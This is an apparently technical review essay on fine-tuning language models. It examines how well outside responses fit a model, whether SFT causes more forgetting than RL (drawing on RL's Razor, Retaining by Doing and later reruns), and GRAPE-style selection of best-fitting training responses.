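### Style or substance?

Most tokens in an outside response scored about the same as tokens in the model's own responses. A few extreme outliers produced most of the mismatch, and according to Zhang and colleagues these are often conjunctions and transitional words. Grammar determines most of a sentence, whoever writes it, but writers differ in how they join one step to the next. In one correct dataset solution to a competition problem, 3.1% of the tokens scored below −5. The whole solution averaged −0.251, and those tokens lowered the average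 by at least 0.157.

If that is typical, fit largely measures style. A proof that says "hence" could be a poor fit for a model that usually writes "so", even though the mathematics is identical. Anyone preparing training data could then remove much of the mismatch by changing the wording without changing the content.

But an outlier can also mark the start of an unfamiliar method. The dataset solution used Vieta's formulas, which give the sum and product of a quadratic's roots without solving for them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved for each root and squared it. A token that introduces Vieta's formulas may be improbable because the model would not have used them, and φ can't distinguish such a token from an unusual connective.

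Separating the effects of wording and method would require varying the wording while keeping the method fixed, and then doing the reverse. Ren and colleagues came close to the first test when they found that the same redundant PIQA answers had a perplexity of 4.03 after a redundant example and 6.72 after a direct one. Style alone can evidently change perplexity substantially, but it is still unclear how much an unfamiliar method would change it if the wording were familiar.

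### Tracking the gap during training

All of these measures describe a response before training starts, but its fit can change during training because the model changes while the dataset stays fixed. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) track this mismatch with policy-label divergence, the forward KL divergence from the training responses' distribution to the current model's, averaged over prompts. They also designed a training method to reduce it.

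When each prompt has one reference response, policy-label divergence is the SFT loss. This loss keeps falling on the training examples, so Khan and colleagues estimate the divergence on held-out examples from the same task. Their estimate is therefore the usual validation loss, interpreted as policy-label divergence. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B during SFT on MATH, a set of competition problems. ARC-Challenge is a science test outside the training task.

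| Training step | Held-out divergence | MATH (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 48.1 | 66.9 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 56.5 | 52.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 61.2 | 49.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 62.4 | 45.2 |

Khan and colleagues interpret the rise in divergence after step 1,000 as the model drifting away from its supervision, and they consider that drift a major cause of forgetting. The table only partly supports this. ARC-Challenge fell by 21.7 points in all, 14.6 of them while the divergence was still falling. As the divergence falls, the model comes to resemble the dataset more closely, and it may be moving away from its original behavior in the process. They did find that higher divergence went with more forgetting across different kinds of SFT. They left reinforcement learning out of that comparison because its training text has no fixed source to measure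 divergence from.

### Correctness and usefulness

A response can fit a model well and still be wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own attempt at the competition problem averaged +0.043, well above the dataset solution's −0.251, but its last line gave 1 + 8076/8092 as 2 after otherwise sound working. On questions that the model had failed eight times in a row, its further attempts were all wrong and still had positive average scores. When Zhang and colleagues showed the model the reference solutions to these questions and asked it to rewrite them in its own style, the answers were all correct but averaged −0.113. Selecting for fit therefore requires a separate check on correctness.

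Fit doesn't show whether a response will teach a model anything. A model's own unfiltered samples fit it well but on average teach it nothing. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested the link between fit and learning by training five base models on maths solutions from eleven teacher models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the solutions with the lowest average loss per token, 0.55, led to a score of 47.6%. Solutions with a loss of 0.65 led to 52.0%, and those with a loss of 1.36 to 42.7%. Across all five models, the rank correlation between average loss and later performance was only 0.49. The correlation was 0.65 for a quality score based on word frequencies, which doesn't depend on which model is being trained.

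Yang and colleagues got a correlation of 0.86 by combining the loss with each token's rank, which is its place in a list of all possible tokens from most to least probable. They divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the losses, so the measure favours tokens that are improbable but still near the top of the list. The result depends on a cap on the ranks, which stops very unlikely tokens from dominating the sum. When the cap was 50 instead of 100, the correlation fell to 0.70.

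## Does training on outside responses make a model forget?

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so teaching it chemistry can make it worse at writing code. Researchers call this loss forgetting and measure it on tasks outside the training data. In 2025, two groups independently reported that SFT on outside responses causes much more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and both attributed the difference to on-policy data. Reruns published in November 2026 show that most of the forgetting in one of the two studies came from the choice of learning rate and batch size.

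### Forgetting at equal skill

A fair comparison of how much SFT and RL make a model forget needs models that have gained the same amount on the new task, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varied settings such as the learning rate, and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools, and they trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry, and the researchers kept only correct ones. For RL on the language models, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

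They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. RL left the old scores nearly unchanged as the new skill grew. SFT reached similar skill but lost old abilities. The loss was steepest in maths, where even small gains came with a sharp fall in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept more of their old abilities while accuracy on the new task was moderate, then lost them quickly as it rose further. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern in chemistry.

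To find out what drives forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a standard set of handwritten digits to build ParityMNIST, a task small enough to repeat thousands of times. A network sees a digit and must name any digit of the same parity. A picture of a 4 therefore has five right answers (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8), just as most prompts to a language model have many acceptable responses. They first trained a small network on this task together with FashionMNIST, which asks for the type of clothing in a picture. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity.

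Across roughly 500 runs per method, KL(start‖trained) predicted forgetting well. This is the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models, averaged over the starting model's answers to new-task inputs. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and RL runs and both kinds of SFT run fell on the same curve. The reverse direction, KL(trained‖start), did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activations 0.52 to 0.55. In the language models, the R² for KL(start‖trained) was lower, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attributed to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

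If KL matters more than the algorithm, a network trained by SFT on the right labels should forget as little as one trained by RL. To test this in the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues took the starting network's probabilities for each image, computed the closest distribution that gave only digits of the right parity, and drew SFT labels from it. Networks trained on these ideal labels kept more of their skill at classifying clothes than the RL networks did, at the same accuracy on digits. Networks trained by ordinary SFT on an RL-trained network's answers matched RL's trade-off between learning the digit task and forgetting clothes.

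RL differs from SFT in two ways that could keep KL low. It trains on the model's own samples, and it pushes down wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | Raises correct responses only | Also lowers incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed outside responses | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE, which has no baseline, amounts to SFT on the model's latest correct answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. In both forgetting and KL, 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. Retention therefore depended heavily on the source of the training text and little on whether training lowered the probability of wrong answers.

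### The nearest correct distribution

A lemma in *RL's Razor* explains why training on a model's own correct samples should move it so little. Suppose the starting model gives three answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last two are right. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answer, which leaves the right ones at 0.75 and 0.25. The lemma is that this distribution has the smallest KL(trained‖start) of all distributions that are always right.

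The proof needs one line of algebra. Write p for the starting distribution, S for the set of right answers, and q for any distribution that gives only right answers. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p restricted to S) − log p(S)

where "restricted to S" means with the wrong answers deleted and the rest rescaled. The last term doesn't depend on q. The first can't be negative, and it is zero only when q is the rescaled distribution, which is what rejection sampling produces.

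In the example, p(S) is 0.4, so the smallest possible divergence is −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats. A dataset that always teaches the rarest right answer requires a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.30 nats. Both datasets contain only right answers, so the extra 1.39 nats only change which right answer the model prefers. An outside writer who happens to favour the model's rarest phrasing adds this extra divergence on every prompt.

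Shenfeld and colleagues extend the lemma to a theorem about RL with rewards of 1 and 0. They describe training as a repeated cycle of filtering the model's samples and fitting the model to those that remain. Under certain conditions, this cycle ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(trained‖start). One condition concerns the geometry of the set of policies the model can represent, and they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet it.

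The theorem also concerns a different quantity from KL(start‖trained), which best predicted forgetting. In the example, KL(start‖trained) is infinite for any model that never gives the wrong answer, because the starting model gives it 60% of the time. If the trained model still gives the wrong answer 1% of the time and keeps the right ones at three to one, KL(start‖trained) is 2.09 nats, and it grows as the mistake gets rarer. For any fixed rate of mistakes, both directions of the KL divergence are smallest when the right answers keep their original proportions, so they lead to the same ideal labels. But KL(start‖trained) can also be high just because the model has stopped making an old error, which isn't forgetting in the usual sense.

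The theorem also differs from practice in that its proof assumes the model fits the filtered distribution completely, or very nearly, before it samples again, whereas real RL takes a small step and resamples. Each step raises a right answer's score in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer, so the ratio of the more common right answer to the less common one grows. In the example, it grows from three to one to about 24 to one by the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, if every answer has its own adjustable score and the steps are tiny. The resulting model is still much closer to the starting model than one that always gives the rarest answer. SFT on a large enough batch of filtered samples from the starting model would end closer still, so the lemma supports that kind of SFT better than it supports RL.

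### Gains and losses in *Retaining by Doing*

*Retaining by Doing* covers more model families and a different set of tasks. Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks. IFEval tests whether a response obeys checkable instructions, such as a length limit. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Countdown asks for an equation that reaches a target number. For SFT, they used correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. They measured forgetting on the two tasks they had not trained, on competition maths, and on two safety tests, because fine-tuning often erodes refusals. Each cell below gives the change on the trained task and then the average change on the others, in percentage points:

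| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |
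| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

The result seems odd at first because SFT minimises forward KL, the mode-covering direction, which should preserve old behavior, while RL corresponds to the mode-seeking direction, which should abandon it. Chen and colleagues examine this with one-dimensional bell curves. A curve centred at −3 represents the old behavior, and a narrower curve centred at 3.5 represents the new task. They count the task as learned when the overlap between the model's curve and the new task's curve has increased by 0.9, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap.

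When Chen and colleagues represented the model as a single bell curve that starts over the old behavior, reverse KL forgot more than forward KL, as the textbook intuition predicts. Learning the new task lost 0.70 of the old overlap under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. They then used two bell curves, one over the old behavior and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other nearly unchanged, whereas forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve version more realistic because a pre-trained language model has many modes. RL's protection against forgetting also has limits in this version, since reverse KL began to forget too when the spare curve started farther from the new task.

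The two-bell comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction. As *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out, the forward-KL runs fitted only new-task data, while the reverse-KL runs fitted a mixture that included the old behavior. Forward KL on the same mixture would also have trained on old samples, a standard remedy for forgetting. The forward-KL run that forgot also used a learning rate of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for reverse KL. At 0.01, forward KL failed to learn the new task in the time allowed. The two-bell model also has no prompts, whereas language models usually forget on prompts quite unlike those in their training data.

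The ablations on real models are better evidence. GRPO in these runs penalized KL divergence from the starting model, and removing the penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. This also weakens the bell-curve account, in which the penalty puts the old behavior into RL's target. Chen and colleagues then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which doesn't use GRPO's advantage estimate. Forgetting stayed low, and they conclude that the advantage estimate mainly affects how much the model learns. The table mostly supports this, although REINFORCE often learned much less, which makes forgetting easier to avoid. On IFEval, the Llama model gained about as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO but lost twice as much elsewhere.

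### What a lower learning rate changes

Lambert files both studies under "implicit regularization", a resistance to forgetting that comes from the structure of on-policy training itself. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with the released data and changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size. The table gives the change on the trained task and the average change on the others:

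| Model and task | SFT, released settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On MMLU with the larger model, the retuned SFT run learned more than the original and forgot nothing, though every training response still came from Llama 3.3 70B. It used a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.00005, and a batch of 16 examples instead of 128. The smaller batch gives eight times as many updates per epoch, so the model can learn as much while changing less at each update. On the 1B model, GRPO still forgot less than SFT on both tasks, without being retuned as SFT was.

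The learning rate for the 8B model also differs between *Retaining by Doing*, which gives 0.000005, and its released training script, which uses 0.00005. Joshi and colleagues reproduced the large losses with the script's rate, while a run at 0.000005 with a batch size of 32 lost only 1.6 points on IFEval. The published results therefore appear to have used the script's rate. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown because the released SFT answers contain only equations, with no reasoning. This lack of reasoning further disadvantages SFT in the Countdown column, separately from any effect of who or what wrote the answers.

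*RL's Razor* is harder to explain away like this, because Shenfeld and colleagues swept learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batch sizes down to 16. Those ranges include the settings Joshi and colleagues found to be the best compromise for SFT in chemistry, a learning rate of 0.00003 and a batch size of 16. Yet the two groups reach different conclusions from the same chemistry benchmark. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Joshi and colleagues raised accuracy from 33.9% to 68.6% with SFT and lost an average of 1.4 points across nine older abilities. Choosing settings for chemistry accuracy alone gained another 2.2 points in chemistry but lost another 7.1 on the older abilities. If the last few points of accuracy cause most of the forgetting, both groups may have found the same tradeoff and disagree about how much forgetting is acceptable. Joshi and colleagues did not run RL on chemistry, so their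 results don't show how a well-tuned RL model would have compared.

Low learning rates don't always solve the problem. On questions from the American bar exam, the best SFT compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than three points, SFT gained only 7.3. A form of on-policy distillation gained 18.5 under the same limit, and it generally tolerated a wider range of learning rates before the damage became severe. On-policy training may therefore give developers a margin for error even where careful SFT can match it. (Losses that limit how far a model drifts aim at a similar margin.)

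Much of the measured forgetting also seems to be a loss of usable output more than of knowledge. After aggressive SFT on tool use, Joshi and colleagues' model fell from 73.3 to 40.1 on instruction following and from 64.0 to 47.4 on programming, but only from 71.8 to 70.5 on MMLU. At the highest learning rate they tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form writing and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. In the earlier study, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of chat comparisons against GPT-4 before training and none after SFT on Countdown. After two epochs of training on bare equations, the model probably answers in a form that no judge would prefer, even if it retains its knowledge.

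### Does KL predict forgetting?

Chen and colleagues used their two smallest models to test Shenfeld and colleagues' KL relation, and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(start‖trained) and forgetting. Each table cell gives the average drop in score on other tasks, in points, followed by the KL. Self-SFT trains on correct samples drawn once from the starting model.

| Model and task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
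|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The figure of 0.52 understates the relation between KL and forgetting because it pools tasks whose KL values differ enormously in scale. A Countdown model with a KL of 70.6 had forgotten nothing, while an MMLU model with a KL of 39.3 had lost 34.6 points. Within a single task, the correlations are 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, but each rests on only six data points and mostly reflects the wide gap between GRPO and everything else. Between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the higher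 KL forgot more in only two of the six pairs. KL therefore distinguishes RL from SFT quite reliably, but it gives someone preparing data little help in choosing between two SFT datasets.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that a model kept more of its old abilities after RL than after SFT, despite a larger KL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and then continued training the SFT model with RL. The RL model still used about 68% of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on to answer, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The larger KL is awkward for the KL account but doesn't refute it. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' relation uses KL on the new one, and the RL model had already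 been through SFT. A model can also reword its answers to old questions a good deal without getting them wrong.

KL may rise alongside forgetting without causing it. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old ones. A high learning rate can raise both KL and forgetting, in which case lowering KL by choosing different text might not reduce forgetting much. The best evidence that KL does matter is the toy experiment with ideal labels, where changing only the labels reduced forgetting. Nobody can compute such labels exactly for a language model, because the set of correct responses is too large to list.

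Some evidence suggests that a language model forgets less when its teacher is more similar to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B after training both on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma forgot across a much broader set of tasks, and the Qwen student even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside its training. The paper attributes this to compatibility between teacher and student. However, Gemma had already been instruction-trained, while the Qwen student started as a base model, so Gemma also had more learned behavior to lose.

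### Which prompts does RL skip?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, credit a different feature of RL. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering datasets, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its peak on each dataset by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. SFT lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5 to 30.6, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed average accuracy by only half a point, though training became unstable and needed restarts. Asking for answers without written reasoning changed average accuracy only slightly more.

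They attribute this to GRPO's advantage, which is zero whenever all the samples for a prompt earn the same reward. RL therefore doesn't update the model on prompts that it always gets right or that are far too hard for it. SFT trains the model towards the reference answer on every prompt, with the largest updates where the model assigns that answer the lowest probability.

Chen and colleagues regard their REINFORCE runs as evidence against this, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the same of 1–0 REINFORCE. Neither test rules it out completely. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a prompt that the model never solves still produces no update, because there is no correct sample to learn from. On a prompt that the model always solves, the updates average out to zero. On-policy sampling with a filter therefore skips prompts the model never solves, with or without an advantage formula, so the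 two explanations overlap more than either side acknowledges.

One of Lai and colleagues' experiments is mild evidence against their explanation. Before running GRPO, they removed the prompts on which the model's trial answers earned too little reward. If those prompts had contributed almost nothing, retention should have stayed about the same, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their main comparison also has the familiar weakness that the two methods used different settings. SFT used a learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 24, while RL used a tenth of that rate with batches of 512. GRPO also learned less on some tasks, reaching 41.3% on PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, compared with 62.2% for SFT.

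### Why does a model forget after training on its own correct answers?

The Self-SFT results are the hardest for the on-policy explanation to account for. Chen and colleagues drew five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and trained on them for two epochs. By the lemma, these are samples from the correct distribution nearest to the starting model, the best target available. Yet Llama 1B lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, more than it lost when trained on the 70B model's answers. Self-SFT caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT in three of the six pairs in the table and more in the other three. Self-SFT also skips the prompts that the model can't solve, so skipping them is not enough to prevent forgetting.

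Drawing new samples during training greatly reduced forgetting. On IFEval and MMLU, Qwen models trained with Iterative-SFT, which redraws the samples each epoch, matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on text saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself, even though a different copy of the model generated the text. Samples evidently don't need to be completely fresh to limit forgetting, though a single early batch was not enough.

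This is consistent with the lemma, which describes a complete distribution over correct responses, whereas a dataset contains only a handful of strings. If the starting model answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time, the nearest correct distribution is 0.92 nats away from it. If the tokens of a hundred-token correct answer average −0.3 nats, the starting model gives the whole string a log-probability of −30. A model that has memorised that one string is therefore 30 nats away, and one that has memorised five such strings equally well is 28.4 nats away. The first pass over the samples pushes the model roughly towards the nearest correct distribution, but every repeat pushes it towards those particular strings. Iterative-SFT replaces the strings before the model can memorise them.

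Repetition is probably not the main cause, though. Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting began early in training, and that a third epoch at a low learning rate barely changed retention. They trained on outside responses, but there is no obvious reason why repeating a model's own answers would be more harmful.

The learning rate is the more likely cause. The Llama 1B and Qwen 1.5B runs used 0.0001, the rate at which ordinary SFT lowered Llama 1B's MMLU score by 24 points in the later reruns. Chen and colleagues also tried Self-SFT at 0.00001. It forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs, and they took this as a sign of an unavoidable trade-off. They reported the same trade-off for SFT in general, but Joshi and colleagues largely removed it for outside responses by reducing the batch size along with the learning rate. It is reasonable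 to guess that the same change would work for Self-SFT, but their reruns did not include it.

The lemma also covers only the training prompts. It identifies the smallest change in how a model answers them, but forgetting happens on other prompts, whose answers depend on the same weights. A noisy, oversized update can damage those weights even when the target is ideal. To separate the effects of stale samples from those of bad settings, researchers would have to draw enough responses from the frozen starting model to use each one only once, then train on them at several learning rates and batch sizes.

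## Does picking the best-fitting response from a pool help?

Developers often reuse prompts across datasets, so many prompts already have answers from different people or models. A developer can choose an answer that fits the model from among these, without generating new text. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduced GRAPE, the version of this idea used for comparison in most later work.

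### How GRAPE works

GRAPE first gathers a pool of responses to each instruction, from existing datasets or by sampling several models. It then computes each response's probability under the starting model, which is a raw pre-trained model in these experiments. GRAPE keeps the most probable response to each instruction and fine-tunes the model on these responses with the standard SFT loss. Scoring takes one forward pass per response and no gradients, so it takes much less compute than selection methods that train an extra model first.

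Ranking responses by their total probability would favour short answers. The preprint of *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* mentions only conditional probability, even in its appendix. The conference abstract specifies a normalised probability, and Zhang, Dai and Peng state on their project page that the normalisation is for length. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) write the score as the average log-probability per token. Choosing the response with the highest average is the same as choosing the one with the lowest perplexity, so GRAPE also tends to favour repetitive text.

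Zhang, Dai and Peng advise against sampling responses from the starting model itself, because a base model can't yet write good enough answers, and training on its own text could reinforce its biases and teach it nothing new. Their tests with self-generated data went badly. They still want the data to stay close to the pre-trained distribution, because a small SFT dataset could distort abilities the model learned from a vast amount of text. An outside response can be close to what the model would write and still contain a solution the model would rarely find alone.

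### The UltraInteract experiment

Zhang, Dai and Peng first tested GRAPE on UltraInteract, a set of about 80,800 coding, maths and logic problems with more than 280,000 worked solutions. They added roughly ten times as many solutions from six other models and removed those with wrong answers. GRAPE then picked as many solutions per problem as the original dataset had. One baseline used the original solutions, another used only solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool, and a third used three times as many solutions drawn at random. The table gives each model's average over nine coding and maths scores:

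| Starting model | Original | Llama 405B only | Random, three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE did best with all four models, though by very different margins. Its largest lead over training on the 405B model's solutions was 13.8 points, with Qwen2.5 7B. The pool included solutions from Qwen2.5 72B, which are probably easy for a smaller Qwen model to predict. Training on the 72B model's solutions alone might have produced much of the same gain, but that baseline is missing.

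It is also strange that Llama 3.1 8B did worse after training on three times as many correct solutions than after training on the original data. Much of the drop came from maths questions that the model answers by writing a program. Its score on these fell from 31.0 to 11.2, and this score accounts for nearly a third of GRAPE's lead over the larger dataset. Mixing the formats of several models may have done as much harm as poor fit.

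One row of the results appears to contain a copying error. After training on the original data, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B have identical scores on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems: 14.6 with written reasoning and 10.5 with programs. Qwen scored four times as high as Llama on competition maths in the same comparison, so its TheoremQA scores are probably wrong. Without TheoremQA, GRAPE's lead over the original data for Qwen falls from 11.6 points to 7.4. Its leads over the other two baselines don't depend on the suspect scores.

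The best control would have been a random selection of the same size from the same pool, but the closest comparison is an ablation that trained Mistral 7B on one solution per problem. Training on the most probable of the original solutions gave an average score of 29.8, compared with 27.1 for a random solution from the enlarged pool. Training on all 280,000 original solutions gave 32.7, so discarding correct solutions lowered the average even when the most probable one was kept.

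### Selecting from existing datasets

The second experiment has the missing control. Zhang, Dai and Peng combined the SFT and preference data of two open projects, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, keeping only the preferred response from each preference pair. They found 350,400 instructions with at least two different responses, about 1.03 million responses in all, and generated nothing new. The scores are averages over tests of chat, reasoning, knowledge, maths and programming:

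| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable response | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random response | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| GRAPE | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Every response in the pool | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Pool plus all other SFT data | 1.58 million | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

The preprint labels the first row "Highest", which would make it the same as GRAPE. The row is almost certainly the lowest-probability baseline, because the text describes such a baseline and no other row matches it. The text also reports that low-probability responses harmed performance, and these rows score below random selection.

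On that reading, the results for all three models are in the order the fit hypothesis predicts. GRAPE beats a random choice by 2.5 to 3.8 points with the prompts, pool and number of examples held fixed. These gains are smaller than the headline gains from UltraInteract, but they are much better evidence. GRAPE also beats training on the 1.58 million examples by 2.7 to 6.2 points, though the larger dataset gave the model about 4.5 times as many updates.

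The evidence that GRAPE works by preserving the pre-trained model is weaker. Zhang, Dai and Peng found that the weights moved less when training on GRAPE's data than on the least probable responses, but the differences were small. Llama 3.1 8B's weights moved 8.196 and 8.202 respectively, and even the largest difference, for Qwen, was only half a per cent. Llama scored 64.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with GRAPE and 63.1 with random responses. The gain on MATH was larger, from 27.9 to 32.1. Most of the improvement seems more likely to come from learning the trained skills better than from forgetting less.

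Selection also helped when all the candidates came from one model. Zhang, Dai and Peng sampled ten responses per instruction from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept the most probable one under Mistral 7B, and trained Mistral on the selected responses. The trained model won 33.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. Training on an existing dataset of responses from the same 72B model gave a win rate of 24.3%. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers reduced the lead from 8.8 points to 2.3.

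Just and colleagues found a similar effect in maths. They divided one teacher's correct solutions into thirds by average log-probability and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, average accuracy was 32.0% for the least probable third, 34.9% for the middle and 38.2% for the most probable. Before this training, the model scored 35.3%, so only the most probable third improved it. The thirds may also have contained different problems, which would make this a weaker test than choosing among answers to the same prompt.

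### The strongest teacher is not always the best

GRAPE's results with Llama 405B fit a wider pattern in which stronger models are not always better teachers. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) had found that better reasoners made better teachers, and that the accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter student closely followed its teacher's. But the student and all the teachers were versions of GPT-3. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) found the wider pattern when it compared teachers from different model families on the same general instructions. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that the best teacher also depends on the student's size. Larger students learned well from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, while small ones could do better with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as their teacher, or with shorter reasoning.

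Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with five students and eleven teachers. The teachers were thinking models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and they all answered the same 5,000 maths problems. A teacher's own maths score had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with its students' scores, and its number of parameters had almost no correlation with them (0.01). All five students did better with Magistral-Small, whose own maths score was 71.0%, than with GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 88.3%. Llama 3.1 8B learned about as much from a Qwen3 teacher with 4 billion parameters as from DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion.

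Yang and colleagues conclude that the value of a trace depends heavily on the student. Their results support this for some teachers, such as DeepSeek R1, which was among the top three for Qwen3-14B but seventh for Qwen2.5-3B. But Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher for every student, and GPT-OSS-120B was the second worst. Across the eleven teachers, the scores of Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B have a rank correlation of 0.89, although the two students come from different families. Some traces, even from strong teachers, seem to be poor training data for nearly any student of this size, whatever their fit.

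### Long traces from several teachers

GRAPE's rule does poorly on a pool that mixes different teachers' answers, where a good selection rule should be especially useful if teachers differ this much. Just and colleagues pooled correct traces from DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, often more than 12,000 tokens long, and chose one per problem. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, training on the most probable traces gave 41.2% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for random ones. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the most probable traces did worse than random ones, with 63.2% accuracy compared with 65.1%.

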